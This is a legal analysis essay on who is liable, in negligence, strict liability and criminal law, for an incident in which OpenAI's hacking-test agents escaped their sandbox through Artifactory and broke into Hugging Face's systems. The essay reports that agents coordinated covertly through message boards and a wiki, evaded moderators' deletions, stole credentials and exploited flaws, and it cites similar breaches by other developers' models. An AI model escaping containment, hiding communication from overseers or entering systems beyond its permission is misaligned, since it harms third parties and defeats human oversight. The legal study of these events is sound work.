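The law requires only that the general kind of event be foreseeable, not the precise way it happens. In *Bigbee v. Pacific Telephone* (1983), a car ran off the road and hit a man in a telephone booth whose door had jammed. The Supreme Court of California held that he could take his case against the companies responsible for the booth to a jury. The event that had to be foreseeable was a car hitting someone in the booth. Similarly, OpenAI had to foresee that hacking agents might get out through Artifactory and interfere with other people's computers, but not which line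 of Artifactory's code would fail.

By July 7, OpenAI had good reason to foresee at least the escape. Agents had reached the internet through Artifactory in May, and in June they had exploited a previously unknown flaw in it. Since the agents were taking a hacking test, it was hardly surprising that they found another. They had not needed a flaw to create the first message board, because OpenAI had given them a shared credential that let them write files.

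It is harder to show that OpenAI should have foreseen the attack on an outside company. OpenAI would describe the harm narrowly, as a coordinated attack by a group of agents on a third party, which had no known precedent. IAPS describes an earlier case in which Anthropic's model Claude broke out of a sandbox, but a simulated user had told it to, and it did not attack anyone. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR later counted 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. The count shows that such behavior was common, but it was published after the attack, so it does not show that OpenAI knew how common the behavior was.

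The case that OpenAI was careless is stronger if its staff knew before July 7 that its agents had misused other people's systems in either of two earlier episodes. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) describes a separate group of OpenAI agents that used a little-visited programming site as a message board for about two months. They made more than 15,000 edits, and when the site's moderators began deleting pages in June, one agent posted a way around the deletions. The activity stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI, which the researchers who found it took as a sign that staff had noticed. The software developer Willison also links to a report that OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems, a public library of software packages, in May. OpenAI has not said when it learned of the wiki activity.

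Based on the public evidence, OpenAI should have foreseen by July 7 that restarting the tests risked another escape and some misuse of outside systems. The case that it should have foreseen this by late May is weaker, because it depends on how much one team understood.

### Whether one team's knowledge counts as the company's

OpenAI also says that the leaders handling the July 5 incident did not know about the message board or understand how significant the agents' communication was. This may be true, and it would explain why they repaired Artifactory as if it had an ordinary security fault, but it does little to help the company in a negligence case.

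American law generally treats what employees learn in the course of their work as the company's knowledge, provided the information matters to their duties. OpenAI could try to exclude the knowledge of the team that noticed the message board in late May, if security was not that team's job. It could not easily exclude the knowledge of the June 27 responders, whose job was to investigate security alerts. They had identified the board eight days before the leaders took over, so the leaders needed only to find out what their own responders had already established.

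Negligence also covers what a company should have known. If warnings did not reach the people who could stop a test, the failure to pass them on may itself be a breach. OpenAI now plans clearer rules on who must respond to a warning and who can approve a restart.

### The problem of hindsight

OpenAI is right that earlier signals look clearer in hindsight. It ran agents on a huge scale, and most of what they did was harmless. Willison thinks the monitoring was lax, but finds it understandable that a company training a model on thousands of tasks at once might overlook a few agents leaving notes in file names.

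The hindsight defence is reasonable for the events that OpenAI reconstructed later, such as the first file that an agent is known to have written to Artifactory, on April 20, and the notes of mid-May. It would be unfair to blame staff for missing each of these among millions of records. But the defence is weak for the warnings of June 27 and July 5, which OpenAI's own tools raised at the time and its own staff investigated.

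ExploitGym agents are supposed to behave like hackers, so the on-call staff may have taken a scan of the internal network as a sign that the test was working. That could make their June 27 decision an understandable mistake. It excuses OpenAI less, because the company left such a decision to on-call staff without a clear rule for stopping a test when agents went beyond their targets.

### What other developers were doing

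OpenAI could defend itself by showing that it took as much care as its competitors, since courts accept usual industry practice as evidence of reasonable care. Disclosures after the Hugging Face incident give this defence some support.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and, in a July 30 report that Willison quotes, disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations, the earliest in April. The incidents involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. Anthropic had told Claude that the test was a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding with its testing contractor had left the connection open. Claude mostly used basic methods such as guessing weak passwords. In the most serious incident, it uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, and 15 real computers ran the package before the library's defences removed it about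 an hour later.

Meta disclosed a similar incident on August 5. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta blamed Irregular, an outside testing company, for accidentally giving a Meta model internet access. The model then exploited a security flaw in another company's service. Paganini (2026) concluded in *Meta AI Model Hacked a Company During Testing* that such breaches were no longer a one-off. Google had known since July that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems during a test run by Irregular in May, and confirmed it in September.

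These cases suggest that weak containment and poor monitoring were widespread. Anthropic did not notice its April incident until it searched old records in July. But the comparison also counts against OpenAI. In the Anthropic and Meta cases, somebody had left the internet connected by mistake. OpenAI's agents had to get past the barriers around them, and its staff had seen them do so before. OpenAI also investigated an escape and then restarted the same kind of test two days later, which neither Anthropic nor Meta is known to have done.

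Even if OpenAI had followed industry practice exactly, that would not fully protect it. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm they might have avoided if they had carried working radios to hear the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still held these owners liable because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" behind the precautions available to it. If custom were a full defence, companies could lower the legal standard by all being careless together. That danger is greater in an industry with few companies, where several used the same testing contractor and all were racing to release new models. In a letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) treated the incidents at several developers as evidence that using unreleased models internally is risky, not that each developer had behaved normally.

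OpenAI did not have the other disclosures when it restarted its tests, so they cannot prove what it should have foreseen. They are more useful for estimating the probability of harm (P in Hand's formula) in future cases. After July 2026, no leading developer can plausibly say it did not know that a hacking test might reach a real company.

### The records that would settle foreseeability

Most of the uncertainty about what OpenAI could have foreseen concerns documents that the company should still have. The most useful would be:

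- the messages of the team that noticed the board in late May, which would show what it understood and whom it told;
- the file on the June 27 alert, including the reasons for letting the test continue;
- the approval to restart on July 7, with any assessment of what the agents might do next;
- the emails from the two employees and the executives' replies;
- any reports before July 7 about the German wiki, RubyGems or the use of exposed Hugging Face credentials.

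The case depends most on what the people who approved the restart knew. If they knew about the message board and the earlier internet access, OpenAI would find it very hard to argue that it could not have foreseen another escape. If they thought the only problem was a broken password system, the case would depend on why nobody had told them more. As Forlini noted, OpenAI has not published the instructions it gave the agents, which would show whether it clearly told them to leave outside systems alone.

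### Causation

A claimant must also show that reasonable care would probably have prevented the break-in. This is fairly easy to show because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking tests that OpenAI had resumed on July 7. Keeping the tests paused would have stopped this attack. Cutting Artifactory's internet connection would also have stopped it, unless the agents had found another way out in time.

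Further evidence of carelessness comes from OpenAI itself, which writes that its current monitoring system would have caught the early activity and alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim has limits, because OpenAI improved the system after studying this incident. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident: Reward Hacking Was Not the Whole Story*, doubts that such monitoring offers much practical protection. Recognising misbehaviour in one agent's reasoning is easier than raising useful alarms across millions of runs. Someone also has to act on an alarm, and the person who received one on June 27 let the test continue.

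A claimant could also trace the harm back to May, when OpenAI's internal team noticed the message board. According to a timeline that Willison compiled from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, the company started training a "highly persistent" model 16 days later, on June 11, apparently the one that later led the attack. If OpenAI had closed the board when the team noticed it, the model would not have trained in an environment where agents could use it. But nobody can say with confidence how differently the model would have behaved, so a claimant would do better to rely on the July restart.

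Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers expect better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. That may be true of future agents, but the test for causation in negligence is only whether reasonable steps would probably have prevented this particular harm. OpenAI's best argument on causation would be that a careful company would have restarted the tests anyway after fixing the known flaw, and that the agents would then have escaped through the unknown one. This argument succeeds only if a court accepts that restarting with Artifactory still connected to the internet was reasonable.

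### Damage

Hugging Face plainly suffered a loss, but it is less certain whether it could recover that loss by suing for negligence. Californian courts usually refuse compensation for financial losses when the defendant's carelessness has not injured anyone or damaged the claimant's property. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the state's Supreme Court applied this rule to businesses that lost income when a gas leak drove away their customers.

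Hugging Face could argue that its loss was more than financial, because the agents interfered directly with its servers and altered one of its code repositories. OpenAI could answer that the servers still worked and that Hugging Face lost only money. Courts have not settled how far data and compromised computer systems count as damaged property. Users whose private data the agents read would have a harder case, because they would need to show that the exposure caused them a loss. OpenAI could therefore be found careless and still not have to pay for some of the harm.

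## The case that OpenAI should pay however careful it was

Hugging Face would have to prove what OpenAI should have done differently to win a negligence claim, but not to win under strict liability. Porcaro (2026), who teaches law at Duke University, proposed strict liability for advanced AI in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, eight days after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack. Porcaro puts advanced AI in the same class as blasting with dynamite and handling nuclear waste. American lawyers call such activities "ultrahazardous" or "abnormally dangerous", and they can cause harm even when a company follows every procedure.

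Porcaro starts from the AI companies' own statements that their models are getting better at breaking into computers and out of test environments, and that the guardrails are imperfect. Some risk to other people's systems therefore remains whatever a developer does. Porcaro concludes that whoever runs the activity should bear that risk, since otherwise AI companies profit from it while strangers bear the losses. Judges and juries also wouldn't have to use research that changes every few months to decide what a careful AI developer does.

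### Where the rule comes from

The doctrine goes back to an English case, *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868). A mill owner had a reservoir built on his land, and the water burst through old mine workings into a neighbour's coal mine. The mill owner had not been careless himself, but he had to pay. One of the judges wrote that anyone who brings onto his land a thing "likely to do mischief if it escapes" keeps it there at his peril.

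American courts developed the rule largely in cases about explosives. The American Law Institute, whose Restatements summarise the case law and guide courts without binding them, then extended it to other dangerous activities. The Supreme Court of Alaska traced this history in a 1978 opinion that Justia publishes. In that case, thieves had broken into an explosives store and blown it up to hide the theft. The court still held that the companies responsible for the explosives were liable, because it treated storing explosives as enough by itself. Other courts weigh the circumstances under the Restatement, as Maine's highest court did in a blasting case that Open Casebook reproduces.

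The Alaska decision helps counter OpenAI's statement that no human directed its agents, since the companies in that case had not directed the thieves either. Ramakrishnan notes in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, that a section of California's Civil Code also bars defendants from using an AI's autonomy as a defence to civil liability. That section doesn't make anyone strictly liable, however.

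The 1977 Restatement lists six factors, which the study guide Fiveable summarises. A court considers:

- how high the risk of harm to people, land or movable property is;
- how likely it is that the harm will be great;
- whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk;
- how uncommon the activity is;
- how unsuitable the place is for it;
- whether the danger outweighs the activity's value to the community.

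No single factor has to decide the case. The newer test in Lewis & Clark Law School's *Strict Liability* is shorter and stricter. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common use.

### A hacking test with reduced safeguards

Several of the six factors favour a claimant. OpenAI set agents to work on hacking tasks with reduced safeguards, after other agents had already got out of the test environment. Few companies run such tests. The location was also unsuitable, because OpenAI's machines were connected to the internet through Artifactory. A hacking test on machines with no internet connection would be like blasting in a desert, which threatens nobody.

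The likely size of the harm is more debatable. The agents did limited damage in July, but they got credentials that could have let them do far more. OpenAI would rely most on the value of the activity, because such tests serve safety.

Porcaro has the most trouble with the factor of reasonable care. In *Edwards v. Post Transportation Co.*, a California appeal court refused to apply strict liability to the handling of sulfuric acid, according to LexPlug's case summary. The acid was highly dangerous and not in common use, but experts testified that proper procedures could eliminate the risk, and the court treated that as decisive.

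A federal appeal court reasoned similarly in the best-known American case on the subject, *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), in which a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Sykes, 2007) recounts that the trial judge and the appeal court both considered the Restatement's factors but disagreed about how to apply them. The trial judge imposed strict liability, and the appeal court reversed because care could have prevented the leak, so negligence law was adequate.

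The evidence that OpenAI was careless therefore weakens a strict liability claim. If a longer pause or a disconnected Artifactory would have prevented the attack, OpenAI can argue that the danger was manageable. But OpenAI's main defence to negligence is that the agents escaped through flaws nobody knew about, which is good evidence that care cannot eliminate the risk. A claimant can plead both negligence and strict liability, as the railway company did in *Indiana Harbor*.

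### Tigers and dogs

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed strict liability for AI developers well before the attack. His *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets out the legal argument, and his *Your AI Breaks It?* explains it to general readers by comparing the development of the most advanced AI to keeping a pet tiger. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) applies the proposal to the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

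Weil's main reason is that courts in negligence cases consider too few of the defendant's choices. When an SUV hits a pedestrian, the court considers whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or a lighter car would have been enough. Weil expects courts to treat AI developers the same way, checking for standard safety practices without questioning the decision to build or run the system at all. In OpenAI's case, a court might examine the July 7 restart closely but not consider whether anyone should train a model for persistence and then give it hacking tasks, some of them perhaps impossible.

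Californian law on wild animals shows how much simpler the claimant's task would be. Under the Judicial Council of California's standard jury instruction, *CACI No. 461. Strict Liability for Injury Caused by Wild Animal* (2024), keepers are responsible "no matter how carefully they guard or restrain their animals". The claimant must prove only that the defendant owned, kept or controlled the animal, that the claimant was harmed, and that the animal was a substantial factor in causing the harm. OpenAI has already admitted the equivalent of most of these three points.

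SecureWorld's *AI Agent Accountability Has Gone to the Dogs* (2026) compares AI agents to dogs. When a dog bites someone, the owner is at fault, and "it's never done that before!" is no excuse, because the owner should have learned how the dog behaves in different situations. The article likens agents to the Belgian Malinois in particular, which can easily jump a garden fence built for a golden retriever.

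This is persuasive as a moral judgement, but Californian law is more forgiving to owners of domestic animals. Under the Judicial Council of California's *Strict Liability for Injury Caused by Domestic Animal With Dangerous Propensities* (2025), an owner is strictly liable only if the animal had an unusually dangerous tendency and the owner knew or should have known of it. A separate statute covers dog bites. If a court applied the general rule to agents, the claimant would again have to prove what OpenAI knew before July 11. OpenAI might also argue that its model's cheating was not unusual, since it says all the leading models cheat. In cases the Judicial Council cites, harm from traits that are normal for a kind of animal falls under negligence rather than strict liability.

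This difficulty doesn't arise with a tiger, because the law treats the whole species as dangerous. But the dispute here is about whether advanced AI agents are dangerous as a class, so comparing them to tigers illustrates Weil's conclusion without proving it.

Another criticism is that *Rylands*-style liability is harder to accept when people don't know roughly what can go wrong. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) points out that AI's harms, unlike dynamite's, don't fall within predictable limits. This is a reasonable worry about AI in general, but it matters less for a hacking test, where the obvious danger is the one that occurred, that the agents would hack something.

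### What the rule does to a company's incentives

An example shows how strict liability differs from negligence. Suppose a company is about to run a test that could cause an outsider to lose $30 million, and a $2 million precaution would certainly prevent the loss. Under Learned Hand's formula, skipping the precaution is careless only if the expected loss is more than $2 million.

| | 5% chance of loss | 10% chance of loss |
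|---|---|---|
| Expected loss without the precaution | $1.5 million | $3 million |
| Cost of the precaution | $2 million | $2 million |
| Is it negligent to skip it? | No | Yes |
| Who bears the $30 million under negligence, if the company skips it and the loss occurs? | The victim | The company |
| Who bears it under strict liability? | The company | The company |
| The company's cheaper choice under negligence | Skip the precaution | Take it |
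| The company's cheaper choice under strict liability | Skip the precaution | Take it |

At a 5% chance of the loss, the company would skip this precaution under either negligence or strict liability. Even if it had to pay for every loss, it would rather face an expected bill of $1.5 million than spend $2 million on prevention. If the loss then happens, the company pays for it under strict liability, but under negligence the victim does, although the victim gained nothing from the test.

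The choice of rule also affects whether the company runs the test at all. Suppose the test is worth $1 million to the company after its other costs. At a 5% chance of loss, a company liable only for negligence runs the test, because it can skip the precaution without owing anything. Under strict liability, it expects to pay $1.5 million for a $1 million benefit, so it cancels the test or looks for a safer way to run it.

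Strict liability also gives OpenAI a reason to look for better precautions. If its engineers could find a way to prevent the loss for $1 million, using it would save the company money even if the chance of loss were only 5%. Under negligence, the company has little reason to look, and finding a cheap precaution could even make it liable if it didn't use it. *The case for AI liability* (Weil, 2025) makes this a central part of its argument, because nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe and standard practice may not be good enough.

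Finally, strict liability would leave the two sides less to dispute. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) argues that courts would find it easier to apply than negligence. In the example, the line between careful and careless falls at a break-in probability of about 6.7%, and whether the company owes $30 million depends on which side the court puts it. Nobody could have measured the probability that precisely on July 7.

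The example assumes that victims sue and that the company can afford to pay. Weil acknowledges that some AI disasters could bankrupt any developer, so he proposes punitive damages for near misses. In his illustration, an AI system deceives 100 people into joining a drug trial, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. If using the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected cost would be $2 billion, and each victim would receive another $20 million in punitive damages. Hugging Face could describe the July incident as a near miss, because a tampered model on its platform could have reached many users. But Weil concedes that punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness and that courts dislike awards many times larger than the actual loss. There is also no accepted way to estimate the probability of a catastrophe.

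### The harm was mostly not physical

Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally identified ultrahazardous activities by the risk of injury and property damage. The agents took data and credentials, and Hugging Face spent money on repairs. Porcaro thinks courts could extend the doctrine, especially where a computer attack causes physical harm, but the July incident caused none.

The rule in the 1977 Restatement, quoted in vLex's *Section 39 Ultra-Hazardous Activity* (2012), covers harm to "the person, land or chattels of another". Chattels are movable property, which includes servers. The newer Restatement requires "physical harm", which is harder to show when a password is stolen.

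A claim can be for the cost of repairs, as it was in *Indiana Harbor Belt R. Co. v. American Cyanamid Co* (1987), where a railway company sought $981,022.75, according to Justia, for a chemical clean-up. But the chemical had polluted the ground under the company's yard, and Hugging Face would have to show that its machines suffered something comparable. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), the Supreme Court of California rejected a claim over unwanted emails because they had neither damaged the company's computers nor impaired how they worked. OpenAI's agents went much further than that, so Hugging Face has a respectable argument for the servers it had to rebuild.

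### Careful developers and public benefits

Ramakrishnan's main objection is that strict liability makes a developer pay for all the harm it causes even though it cannot charge for all the good it does. In the invented example, if the test worth $1 million to the company also produced safety knowledge worth $2 million to the public, which the company could not sell, the total benefit would be twice the expected loss of $1.5 million. Under strict liability the company would still cancel the test, because it would bear the whole loss and receive only $1 million of the benefit.

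Weil would have the government subsidise the benefit directly. In the example, a grant of $1 million would bring the test back. He also argues that strict liability discourages AI development only when the expected harm approaches the benefits, which is when developers ought to slow down. Ramakrishnan answers that a general subsidy would not solve the problem, because a developer facing strict liability would still have a reason to block each capability that might lead to a claim. The government would need to reward particular capabilities in particular circumstances, which it is unlikely to manage. Slabe, who is sympathetic to strict liability in civil law, is also concerned about what it would deter. Transporting nuclear waste serves one purpose, so society loses little by deterring some of it, but the uses of AI are not limited in that way.

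These objections are strongest for models that the public uses. Many of Ramakrishnan's examples involve a user who misuses a helpful model, such as a beginner who learns to code from it and then robs a digital wallet. He also notes that courts have generally refused to apply the doctrine to those who sell dangerous things, as opposed to those who use them. In July no customer had misused anything. OpenAI was running its own agents on its own machines, which puts it in the position of a company that uses dynamite rather than one that sells it.

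If developers had to pay for every accident in testing but only for careless accidents after release, some might test less and release sooner. A sensible rule would therefore also have to cover dangerous uses after release, which raises the problem of public benefits again.

Ramakrishnan also warns that strict liability could leave the public knowing less about what went wrong, because claimants who don't have to prove carelessness have less reason to dig out internal emails, safety decisions and warnings. He proposes strengthening negligence law instead. Courts would let a jury infer carelessness when a model does something that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it, and would extend the duty of care to some purely financial losses. Both changes would help Hugging Face, but OpenAI could still defend itself by proving that it had taken care.

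### Which AI counts

A rule for "advanced AI" has to define the term, and the proposals differ. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, argues for strict liability because the creators of AI have admitted that they do not know what it is capable of. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) would apply strict liability to systems that are highly general, capable and autonomous, with exemptions for weaker ones. Ramakrishnan doubts that anyone can draw such lines cleanly. A model that carries out a long cyberattack on its own may seem abnormally dangerous, but it is less clear whether the same is true of one that finds flaws in complicated code, or in simple code. These models differ in degree of risk, which he thinks negligence law already measures.

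Other scholars object to a single rule for all AI. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) opposes across-the-board strict liability, and Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Untangling AI Liability*, favour different rules for different kinds of harm. Neither position rules out strict liability for one narrow activity. A court could define that activity instead of defining advanced AI, for example as running agents that can break into computers, with their usual safeguards off, on a system that can reach the internet.

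A narrow definition of the activity fits the doctrine's requirement that it be uncommon. Weil argues that training and deploying the most advanced models is clearly uncommon because it takes so much computing power. Ramakrishnan replies that dangerous capabilities will soon spread to many developers, and that the newer Restatement excludes all activities in common use. Shavell (2018) argues in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* that this exclusion is a serious mistake because it leaves all common dangerous activities outside strict liability.

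Porcaro wants developers to be liable for harm from both hacking tests and ordinary use of agents, however careful they were. For that rule to apply, an activity has to be both uncommon and impossible to make safe with reasonable care. Hacking tests are rare, but they may fail the second requirement because a developer can make them much safer by cutting the machines off from the internet and copying in the software they need. Agents doing ordinary work often need the internet, so their developers cannot isolate them in the same way, but such use is becoming common and may therefore fail the first requirement.

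### Making the host and the user each liable for everything

Porcaro suggests that the company hosting a model and the person or business using it could be "jointly and severally liable" for the harm. The victim could then recover the whole loss from either, though only once, and whichever paid could try to recover a share from the other. If a user with only $1 million caused the hypothetical $30 million loss, the host would have to cover the rest. Victims would no longer bear the risk that the party at fault can't pay, and hosts would have a strong reason to watch what their customers' agents do.

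Porcaro's suggestion would have made little difference in July, because OpenAI had developed the models, hosted them and set them to work. It would matter more when a business runs an agent on someone else's service, because a small business could then owe the whole of a loss it could not have prevented. Porcaro also mentions only hosts and users, so a developer that published a model for others to run could escape liability. *Keep the Future Human* would impose joint and several liability for both training and operating such systems.

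Weil, who prefers to protect innocent users, helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, that would make the developer pay if an AI system did something that would be a civil wrong if a human did it. The rule would apply only if neither the user nor any business that had adapted the model intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. Because liability would depend on what the system did, a claimant would not have to show that AI is abnormally dangerous. This approach would suit the July attack, because a person who broke into Hugging Face's servers would plainly have committed a civil wrong.

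### What a court or legislature would have to decide

For Hugging Face to win under the existing doctrine, a court would have to find that hacking tests with reduced safeguards remain highly dangerous even when the developer takes reasonable care, that their danger outweighs their value, and that compromised servers count as damaged property. It would also have to add a new kind of activity to a category that judges have kept small. Weil himself writes that treating any software project as abnormally dangerous would be "a substantial doctrinal innovation" and is unlikely to result from applying the present rules mechanically. Under current law, a negligence claim is the safer choice for Hugging Face.

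A legislature would have more freedom, since it could name the activity covered, include data and repair costs, decide whether developers, hosts or users pay, and require them to carry insurance. Porcaro points out that state legislatures could do this without waiting for Congress, since liability for accidents is mainly a matter of state law. Weil also favours legislation, because developers will take more care only if they know the rule in advance. He would require more insurance for more dangerous models, so that an insurer has to judge the risk before a developer deploys the model. Ramakrishnan doubts that insurers can price the risks of technology with so many possible uses, though the risks of a single kind of test would be easier to price. A new statute would normally apply only to later events, so Hugging Face would still have to rely on the courts to recover its losses in July.

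## The case for holding the company criminally responsible

Darryl Slabe, a former lawyer and policy adviser in Australia who now studies AI liability at ERA Cambridge, thinks it would not be enough for a civil court to make OpenAI pay for the damage at Hugging Face. Slabe argues that damages transfer money without marking the conduct as wrong, whereas a conviction publicly condemns it. A criminal court could also order a company to withdraw a model, or put the company on probation with a supervised compliance programme. Prosecutors also don't have to wait for the victim to sue. Hugging Face chose to work with OpenAI on the repairs, which Slabe considers rational for a smaller company that depends on the rest of the industry.

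According to Slabe, no existing crime squarely fits what happened. A person who did what the agents did would have committed a series of offences. But a company's criminal responsibility normally depends on a person with a guilty mind (*mens rea*). American law holds a company responsible for crimes that its employees commit in the course of their work and for its benefit. English law holds it responsible for crimes that a senior manager commits while acting within their authority. An AI agent is not an employee or a manager, and in law it cannot have a guilty mind.

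### How well the hacking laws fit

Lawyers broadly agree with the first half of this argument. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) writes that a human who knowingly broke into another organisation's systems in this way would have violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US federal law against hacking. Above the Law's *OpenAI’s New Model Hacked A Website On Its Own* matches the Act's elements to OpenAI's own announcement, concluding that the agents intentionally entered protected computers without permission and took information. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that reports on the attack would read like an indictment if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

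The main offences in the CFAA and in the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 all require a human who knew what was happening. Ohm's substitution also supplies this missing element.

| Offence | Required state of mind | Fit with what OpenAI's staff are known to have intended |
|---|---|---|
| CFAA: obtaining information | Intentional access without authorisation | Poor. Nobody is known to have meant the agents to enter Hugging Face. |
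| CFAA: computer fraud | Knowing access, with intent to defraud | Poor, for the same reason |
| CFAA: sending harmful code | Knowingly sending it and intending damage | Poor. OpenAI meant the code to run only inside the test. |
| CFAA: reckless damage | Intentional access without authorisation, and recklessness about damage | Partial. There is a case for recklessness but not for intentional access. |
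| UK Act, section 1 | Intent to get access, knowing that it is unauthorised | Poor |
| UK Act, section 3 | Knowledge that the act is unauthorised, and intent or recklessness about impairing a computer | Partial, as with the CFAA's reckless damage offence |

In *AI Gone Rogue*, an alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) suggest that the reckless damage offence might apply to a company that deliberately turns off safeguards and gives a skilled hacking model some connection to the internet, because the company may be disregarding a known risk. But recklessness is enough only for the damage, and the access itself must be intentional. Congress put the word "intentionally" into the Act in 1986 to exclude people who get into a computer by mistake or through carelessness. A prosecutor who proved that OpenAI was reckless about letting its agents out would still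 have to prove that someone there intended them to enter another company's computers.

The precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite don't remove this obstacle. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeal court upheld the conviction of a graduate student, Robert Morris, whose self-copying program had spread through university, government and military computers and crashed many of them. The court held that the prosecution had to prove that he intended the unauthorised access, but not that he intended the damage. Schneier calls the Morris worm another experiment that escaped the lab, and asks how the Hugging Face attack differs from it. Morris wrote his program to get into other people's computers and released it himself, whereas OpenAI built a test environment to keep its agents out of them. In *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), a civil case about a software update that damaged a car, the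 manufacturer had also sent the update on purpose.

British law has the same gap. *OpenAI's Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, concludes that the intent needed for a section 1 offence appears to be absent. It asks whether negligently or recklessly releasing a system that can cause real harm to other people's computers should be an offence. Section 3 already covers some reckless conduct, but only if the defendant knows the act is unauthorised.

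The law professors quoted in AFP's August story were also doubtful. *¿Quién responde cuando una inteligencia artificial actúa por su cuenta?* (2026), the Spanish version published by Teletica, cites a newsletter column by Gabriel Weil. He writes that the law would hold OpenAI responsible if a human employee had broken in, but that for now it treats an AI very differently because hacking laws depend on intent. Matthew Tokson, a law professor at the University of Utah, doesn't think courts are ready to apply the idea of intent to something that isn't human. Rob T. Lee, a non-lawyer who heads research at the cybersecurity training institute SANS, asked on X whether a company can settle the matter by saying it never told the AI to do it.

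Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, gives the most specific reason why a prosecution would probably fail. He says the company would have to be at least grossly reckless, which he explains as being practically certain that the crime would happen and running the system anyway. That is much stricter than the definition of recklessness in the Model Penal Code, on which many American states have based their criminal laws. The Code defines recklessness as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and uses practical certainty to define knowledge.

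OpenAI's decision to restart its hacking tests on July 7 might meet the Code's definition of recklessness. Senator Josh Hawley has called it reckless that OpenAI continued testing after it had detected the behaviour (Stanciuc, 2026, *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*). Above the Law argues that the test lacks the hallmarks of criminal recklessness, because developers routinely remove safeguards to measure a model's hacking ability and OpenAI meant to contain its agents. But that article was published in the week of OpenAI's admission, a month before the company revealed that its staff had investigated earlier escapes.

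Johnson reports that the Justice Department's internal rules also require federal prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. OpenAI's staff found the stolen Hugging Face credentials a week after the intrusion ended, so it is hard to see who at the company could have known those facts during it. Leonard Bailey, who used to run the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge as the statute stands.

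A prosecutor could try to prove that OpenAI had a guilty mind by combining what several employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), an appeal court allowed a jury to attribute the combined knowledge of different employees to their bank. That might help to prove what OpenAI knew about its agents, but combined knowledge does not amount to an intention to enter Hugging Face's servers. Mondaq's *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter* quotes the usual rule that a company's criminal liability "depends on the wrongful intent of specific employees".

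The same problem could come up in civil court. The CFAA lets victims sue only over a violation of the Act, so they too would have to prove its mental elements. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the public interest group that sued OpenAI in September relies on California's computer-access law. Most offences in that law require a defendant to act "knowingly". A civil judge may therefore be the first to decide whether a company can knowingly enter a computer through an agent it did not direct.

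### Whether the next case would be different

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company whose agents attack someone could say it did not know its system might do that, and that further attacks would be at least "knowing". Calo also expects foreseeability to be easier to prove now that such incidents have begun to happen.

Kajunju's argument is stronger for recklessness than for knowledge. As Just Security, a law and policy journal, explains, someone acts knowingly if they are aware of the facts that make their conduct criminal. A company can know that agents sometimes break into outside systems without knowing that a particular agent is about to do so.

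The distinction becomes less clear when a company runs a huge number of agents. Anthropic found six runs among 141,006 in which its model had broken into real organisations. If a company repeated that many runs under the same conditions, with the same independent risk in each, the probability of at least one break-in would be about 99.8%. The company could be practically certain of a break-in without knowing which run would cause it. Courts have been reluctant to treat this kind of statistical knowledge as a guilty mind. For example, a builder of skyscrapers can be almost sure that some workers will die over the decades, but nobody prosecutes the builder for knowingly killing them.

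### What the US government has said

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on CNBC on September 21 that the Hugging Face incident "is the responsibility of the OpenAI management, not a bunch of agents" (Yildirim, 2026, *Treasury Secretary Says OpenAI Managers Are to Blame for Hugging Face Breach*). Three days later, *El Gobierno de EEUU no se cree el relato de OpenAI* (Alcolea, 2026), an article on the Spanish technology site Xataka, relied on his remarks to report that the US government would hold a company responsible if its "uncontrolled" AI committed a crime. The article wrongly describes the television interview as a press conference. The word "crime" is also Xataka's, since Bessent spoke of responsibility and liability in the remarks that these reports quote.

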